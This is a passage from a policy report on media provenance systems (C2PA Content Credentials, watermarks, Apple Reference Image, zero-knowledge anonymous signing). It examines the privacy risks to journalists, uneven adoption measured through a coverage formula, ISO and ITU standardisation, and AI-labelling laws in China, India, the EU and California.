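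The record may also contain the time, the place and the device. Fritz describes a system in which a phone's camera signs all three as it takes the picture. Together, details that may look harmless quickly narrow the search. If 2,000 people in the filmmaker's country use her software, one in 50 of them owns the same camera and one in ten was in the city that day, only about four people fit, assuming camera ownership and location are independent. WITNESS describes a government that maps months of an activist photographer's movements by collecting records from a public store, although no single record is sensitive.

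Removing all this would not guarantee her anonymity. The managers may have seen her filming, and the camera angle could show where she stood. The record helps people who were not there find her, and a valid signature makes her involvement harder to deny.

### What recovery and checking reveal

Durable Content Credentials would make the filmmaker's position worse if the stored record identified her. The press freedom organisation could delete the attached record before publishing the clip, but the watermark would remain in the picture and could lead back to the copy on the server. Even if the organisation destroyed the watermark, a fingerprint search might find the record from a recognisable frame. The filmmaker would need the server's operator to delete its copy, and she might not know the copy exists.

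The risk to journalists depends on what the stored record contains and who can search for it. A record that only identifies the AI model that made an image exposes nobody. A public store containing names and locations would be dangerous, and even a restricted one could attract court orders and thieves. Young and colleagues suggest exploring a shared collection of stores for trusted parties, which could help expose fraudulent records but would also make more information obtainable through a single demand. They also mention a decentralised alternative and call for more research on both.

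Checking a file can expose the person who checks it. If their software contacts a remote server, the operator can log their internet address, approximate location, the time and which file was checked. A reporter who checks a leaked clip could therefore reveal, before publication, that the newsroom has it. Signing can leave similar traces when software requests a timestamp, checks a certificate or uploads a record. According to WITNESS, C2PA's specifications don't require consent or disclosure for any of this.

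Software can avoid some of these contacts by checking an attached record on the user's own device against a stored list of trusted signers. If the record has been stripped, the software has to retrieve it from a remote store, so this remedy for stripping creates new opportunities to observe readers.

Fritz points to an alternative called the Secure Evidence Attribution Label (SEAL), which adds a compact signature to a file's existing metadata and publishes the public key through the internet's domain name system, so a checker does not need to contact a central provenance service. The operator of a name server may still see which domain the checker looked up, but not which picture prompted the request. SEAL does less for the filmmaker, since a signature tied to her own domain would point to her, and a platform can strip SEAL's metadata as easily as any other.

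### Signing without naming the signer

The simplest reply to WITNESS is that C2PA does not require creators to give their names. That reply holds only if creators understand the settings and are free to choose. The filmmaker's distributors chose her software, and a government could require journalists to register before their work can carry a valid record. WITNESS notes that such a requirement would need no change to C2PA's specifications. As signed media becomes more common, viewers may also trust footage less if its creator leaves out the record altogether.

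C2PA also allows redaction, which removes selected statements, such as a location, from a record. Redaction does not hide the certificate, and it cannot change copies that other people already have.

*Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) explains that Google chose single-use certificates for its Pixel 10 phone. Each photograph gets a new certificate, so an outsider cannot use certificates to match two pictures to the same phone. However, the authority that issued the certificates can still recognise each one, and a government could demand its records.

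Paquin, who also contributed to Microsoft's assessment, has built a prototype that removes this link as well. It uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The signer signs a file in the usual way. The software then replaces the identifying parts with a proof that a valid signature and certificate exist, that a trusted authority issued the certificate, and that the file has not changed. The person checking the file never sees the signer's public key, the original signature or the certificate's serial number. Paquin suggests that the proof could also hide which authority issued the certificate, showing only that the authority belongs to a trusted group.

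Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes the work as open-source research. Existing C2PA checkers must be modified to read the anonymous version. The prototype also includes a second method, based on the BBS signature scheme, that lets signers reveal only chosen facts, such as membership of a news agency. C2PA would have to change its specification to support this second method.

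Neither method hides a location left elsewhere in the record, a watermark that leads to a stored copy, or a face reflected in a window. A proof that one of five photographers signed a picture also protects the signer less than a proof that one of 5,000 did. Anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a false statement, and readers who cannot learn who took a picture have to trust the group that admitted the photographer.

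Much of this conflict is avoidable for synthetic media. A label can identify an image as AI-generated without naming the person who requested it, and Fritz notes that the EU's AI Act does not require information about the creator. The conflict is harder to avoid with authentic footage, because people reasonably want to know who vouches for it. The press freedom organisation could verify the filmmaker's clip by other means, remove her record and sign the clip in its own name. If her software had added no watermark and stored no copy, the published file would not identify her through its provenance data. However, the organisation might still know who she is, and a court could order it to identify her.

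## Uneven adoption and the pace of standards

A label on a synthetic image reaches viewers only if the generator marks the image, the mark survives and the platform displays a label. Coverage, the share of synthetic images that viewers see with a label, is therefore a product of three shares:

coverage = share marked × share of those that keep the mark × share of those shown with a label

In a hypothetical case where generators mark 60 per cent of synthetic images, 50 per cent of those keep their mark, and platforms label 40 per cent of the images that still have one, viewers would see a label on 12 per cent of synthetic images (0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.12). If every generator marked its images and nothing else changed, that figure would rise only to 20 per cent. If platforms instead labelled every image that still had its mark, it would reach 30 per cent. For viewers to see a label on half of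 all synthetic images, each of the three shares would have to be about 79 per cent if they were equal. Even then, propagandists could avoid the labels by choosing a generator that adds no mark.

### What companies have adopted

In 2025, World Privacy Forum's *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA* called adoption of C2PA "underway and accelerating", while PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) said that almost no photographs published online carried C2PA records. Both claims can be true, because companies often join a coalition and update their software long before signed pictures become common. According to AgentWiki, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials, had more than 6,000 member organisations by January 2026. Six months later, IPTC found C2PA records in about 0.2 per cent of the images it had fetched.

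PetaPixel criticized the coalition's members for focusing on AI images at the expense of cameras. The biggest AI companies mark much of their output, and Google and OpenAI use C2PA. Adoption is weakest among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can supply software that adds a watermark to each image, but users who run the model on their own computers can delete that step. Training the model to add the watermark itself makes the mark harder to remove, although retraining the model may still weaken it.

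Google has built C2PA into its Pixel camera and photo editor, but Apple chose a different system. In September 2026 it introduced Apple Reference Image, an optional camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. In this mode, the sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's software can change them. If the photographer later wants a verifiable picture, Apple's servers check that signature, convert the raw data into a viewable image and add Apple's signature. The photographer can still edit the ordinary photograph, and anyone who sees the reference image can compare the two.

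Apple (2026) argues that an attacker can compromise a C2PA record anywhere in the editing chain without viewers noticing, and that these records can link a photograph to a person or device. The first criticism is consistent with Microsoft's advice to use secure hardware. The privacy criticism applies less to Pixel phones because Google uses single-use certificates. Apple's signature is the same on every reference image, and Apple can revoke fraudulent images without naming the photographer.

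In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, WITNESS's Sam Gregory (2026) called the design the most reliable capture method yet for showing that a photograph depicts reality. He also noted that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether its fraud checks look for photographs of a screen, a common way to pass off a fake as a genuine capture.

Apple's Reference Image system will cover few pictures at first. It works only on the main camera of two expensive phones, the photographer has to choose the mode before taking the picture, and it launched with restrictions in China and the EU, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative' for iPhone 18 Pro* (2026). It also needs a connection to date pictures precisely. The phone collects a secure timestamp every 15 minutes on average and another after the picture, which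 proves that the photographer took it between the two. A reporter whose phone is offline for two days can prove only that a picture was taken sometime in those two days.

Platforms' own totals are hard to interpret. C2PA (2026) announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, using Content Credentials, watermarks and creators' own declarations. We can't calculate what share of TikTok's AI-generated items this represents without knowing how many there are. If TikTok had labelled only a third of them, roughly the rate in Indicator's test, more than 6 billion others would have no label.

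Live programmes pose a technical problem for broadcasters because software cannot hash the finished file while the programme is still airing. A European Broadcasting Union report (EBU, 2025) listed limited support for live streaming among C2PA's difficulties. 小寺 (2026) reported that Japanese broadcasters still could not carry C2PA records in their over-the-air signal.

One solution is to sign a programme in short segments. *Multimedia authentication framework, workflows and procedures* (Sodagar, 2026), an ITU draft, describes receivers that check each segment as it arrives. If the authentication data is late, the player can show "not yet verified" instead of reporting a failure. An advertisement inserted into the programme can carry its own record, so it need not invalidate the programme's record.

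### Differences between countries

The companies that shape C2PA come mostly from rich countries. AgentWiki lists Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic as its founders, and Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Publicis and Sony among the later members. TikTok, created by the Chinese company ByteDance, joined the steering committee in July 2026. None of these organisations is headquartered in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. Companies that run image generators and platforms need to be involved because they have to implement the specification, but they have less reason to notice what it costs a small newspaper.

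Much of the cost of signing is fixed. A publisher needs a certificate, secure storage for its key, and someone to maintain the software. If these cost 5,000 dollars a year, for example, an agency that publishes 500,000 pictures pays one cent per picture, while a local paper that publishes 2,000 pays 2.50 dollars. Off-the-shelf tools with automatic signing reduce the cost, but the signature may not name the newspaper. Kaptur's *Content provenance grows up* explains that under C2PA's new trust model, the main signature identifies only the camera, program or service that produced the record. A publisher has to use a separate specification to put its own name to a picture.

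IPTC's unsigned metadata is a cheaper way to disclose AI use, since a small publisher can fill in the fields without buying a certificate. *Explaining IPTC metadata* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google and Meta both read it to label AI images. But anyone can change the fields, so they work better for honest disclosure than for settling disputes over authenticity.

China has taken a more centralised approach. Since 1 September 2025, its rules have required AI services to put visible or audible labels on much synthetic content and to add metadata that identifies the service and the item. A mandatory national standard sets the format. Platforms must check for the metadata and sort content into confirmed, possible and suspected AI material, using users' declarations and their own detection where the metadata is missing. These duties cover all three shares in the coverage formula. But they target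 synthetic content and do little for a photographer who wants to prove that a picture is real.

A label can disappear when content moves between a Chinese service and an American platform that use different formats, even though each company follows its own country's rules. This problem is the best argument for AMAS, whose participants include both C2PA and a Chinese government research academy. Buttle and Parokkil argue that international standards can make regulation more coherent and easier to enforce across borders, but they acknowledge that countries "differ significantly" in their ability to write, implement and enforce rules.

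A common standard could help a small regulator by letting it accept another country's test of an image generator instead of running its own laboratory. The regulator would still need investigators and the power to make foreign platforms respond. Buttle and Parokkil observe that Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa often use cybercrime and hate speech laws against disinformation, despite concerns about free expression. Under laws like these, a deepfake detector's mistake could contribute to a prosecution as well as mislabel content.

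Newsrooms in poorer countries are also less likely to have the newest phones, steady connections or staff who can interpret a failed signature check. Free software such as ProofMode solves part of this problem by bringing verifiable capture to ordinary phones, though without the sensor-level protection that Apple has added to its most expensive ones. WITNESS and the Guardian Project began building the tools that became ProofMode more than a decade ago, after people dismissed real footage from Syria and elsewhere as fake.

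### How a draft becomes an ISO standard

ISO (2026) explains in its August bulletin that a technical committee first studies a committee draft (CD) of a standard. Once the committee reaches consensus, the text becomes a draft international standard (DIS), which needs approval from at least 75 per cent of the national bodies that vote. A final draft (FDIS) then goes to a confirmation vote with the same threshold. Because the threshold excludes bodies that do not vote, a text can pass with little participation from countries that lack specialists to review it.

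The project to turn Content Credentials into ISO 22144 began in October 2024 and skipped much of this sequence. By January 2025, ISO's *Authenticity of Information* listed the text as a DIS. It was on a fast track, so a positive vote would have led straight to publication. ASIS&T, an association of information scientists, voted no. In *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*, its reviewers found the technical details fine but objected to outdated references, including an old version of a common metadata vocabulary.

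The project then went backwards. DIN, Germany's standards body, listed it as a DIS in January 2025 in *Authenticity of Information*, but had renumbered it as a CD by July. The draft probably failed to win enough support, though ASIS&T's complaints alone would hardly explain that. DIN still listed it as a CD in July 2026, which normally leaves two rounds of voting. The European Broadcasting Union had expected ISO approval by 2025 or 2026. A related project to add Content Credentials to PDF files relies on ISO 22144. Its committee-stage comment period closed in August 2025, according to *Authenticity of information*, a listing from ISS, Serbia's standards institute.

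| Project | Status in 2025 | Latest listed status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 22144, Content Credentials | DIS in January, CD by July | CD, July 2026 |
| JPEG Trust Part 3, watermarking | "Initiated", July | DIS open to ISO members, June 2026 |
| ITU technical paper on media authentication | First draft, October | Third draft, May 2026 |

JPEG Trust, a family of ISO standards for judging how far to trust an image, has moved faster. ISO published Part 1 in 2025. AMAS's July 2025 technical paper described Part 3, on watermarking, as "initiated", and by June 2026 it was a Draft International Standard, as ISO's *Information technology* shows. But the Japanese Standards Association edition of AMAS's paper describes Part 3 as a planned overview of watermarking mechanisms. An overview could help engineers choose a watermark and still not enable one company's software to read another's marks.

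ITU's work has a similar limit. Sodagar's draft explains where devices and services should create, update and check authentication data, but it leaves the cryptographic algorithms, certificate policies and file formats to other standards. It takes definitions from an ISO vocabulary that the draft lists as a committee draft. ITU also has a watermarking project, X.ig-dw, whose title refers to implementation guidelines.

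### Laws that did not wait

| Rules | When they apply | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | 1 September 2025 | AI services add labels and metadata; platforms check and label content |
| India's amended IT Rules | 20 February 2026 | Services label synthetic media and add lasting metadata where feasible; large platforms check users' declarations |
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market | Providers mark AI output so that machines can detect it |
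| California's AI Transparency Act | 2 August 2026 for large AI providers; 1 January 2027 for large platforms; 1 January 2028 for new cameras | Providers add hidden disclosures; platforms preserve and show provenance; camera makers offer it |

All four sets of rules began to apply while ISO 22144 was unfinished. India published its amendments only ten days before they took effect. In the EU, the 2026 amendment to the AI Act gave providers of existing systems four extra months to comply.

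The laws also affect different parts of the coverage formula. Article 50(2) should raise the share of images with marks, but it does not require platforms to preserve them. California's platform rules address survival and display. Using the earlier invented figures, a law that made every generator comply would raise coverage from 12 to 20 per cent. A law that made every platform preserve marks and show labels would raise it from 12 to 60 per cent, though it would still miss every image that never had a mark.

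California's platform duties apply to provenance data that follows widely adopted specifications from an established standards-setting body. Publication by ISO would settle whether Content Credentials qualify. Without it, a platform could argue that C2PA, an industry coalition, is not such a body, but that argument is weak because C2PA is part of the Linux Foundation and has wide industry membership.

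### Whether faster drafting solves the problem

Defenders of the present system can reply that an industry group should write the specification first and ISO should adopt it later. C2PA moves quickly: it released version 2.3 of Content Credentials in February 2026, and Sodagar's draft was citing version 2.4 by May. Google put C2PA in a phone without waiting for an ISO standard. The disadvantage is that companies subject to labelling laws help to decide how the labels work, without the 75 per cent vote that ISO requires. Frequent revisions can also leave products supporting different versions, as happened with Google's labels on Pinterest. Practical advice came later than the specification, with C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reaching version 1.0 in July, five years after the coalition began.

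Codes of practice can fill some of the gap. The European Commission began work on its voluntary code for marking AI content in November 2025, and its drafters published a first version about six weeks later. That version recommended several layers of marking because no single technique was enough. Groups outside industry can also help shape such a code. Masnick, writing in Techdirt, notes that WITNESS was apparently involved in this one. But companies can decline to sign the code, and it has no direct force outside the EU. Even if it leads a company to use both a record and a watermark, it doesn't ensure that anyone else's software can read them.

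A standard could instead specify the result and leave the technique open. For example, it could require a watermark to survive 95 per cent of a fixed set of crops and compressions, with a false positive rate of at most 0.1 per cent. Such a rule would not become obsolete whenever someone invented a better watermark. The same approach could admit both Apple's camera system and C2PA if each met a test for authentic photographs. The EU law leaves room for this approach. Buttle and Parokkil point out that one of its recitals, which explain the law's aims, allows for watermarks, metadata, fingerprints and other methods.

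Performance rules do not make systems compatible. If ten companies used ten different watermarks, a journalist would need ten readers to check an unfamiliar image. If each reader had a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent and their errors were independent, about one authentic image in a hundred would trigger at least one reader. AMAS's call to harmonise standards is therefore strongest for signed records and access to watermark readers, where software from different companies has to work together. The watermarks themselves can differ as long as an independent laboratory tests them all the same way.

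The opposite complaint is that lawmakers have moved too fast for the technology. The clearest case is text, which Article 50(2) covers as well as pictures. By August 2026 Anthropic had added a watermark to AI-generated text, a change Masnick attributes to the EU rules. A short passage has few words in which to hide a signal, and rewriting can remove it. Masnick objects that even a reliable mark would only show that someone used AI, and would not distinguish a person who used it to correct their English from someone who used it to deceive.

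The laws partly allow for technical limits. The EU requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", and India's duty to add permanent metadata has a similar qualification. Without that qualification, India's rule would be impossible to meet, since a screenshot doesn't copy the metadata. A law can reasonably require a large image service to add marks that survive ordinary editing, which Google's tests suggest is already possible, but not marks that nobody can remove.

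However, how much the word "feasible" requires depends on the test used. A company could test its watermark against mild edits and report that nearly every mark survived, while a regulator using harsher edits could find that the same watermark failed. Article 50(2) refers to the state of the art as technical standards may reflect it, but the standards now in progress mostly cover formats, workflows and guidance. A shared test with published error rates would help regulators more than another way to attach a record, especially regulators that cannot afford to design their own test.
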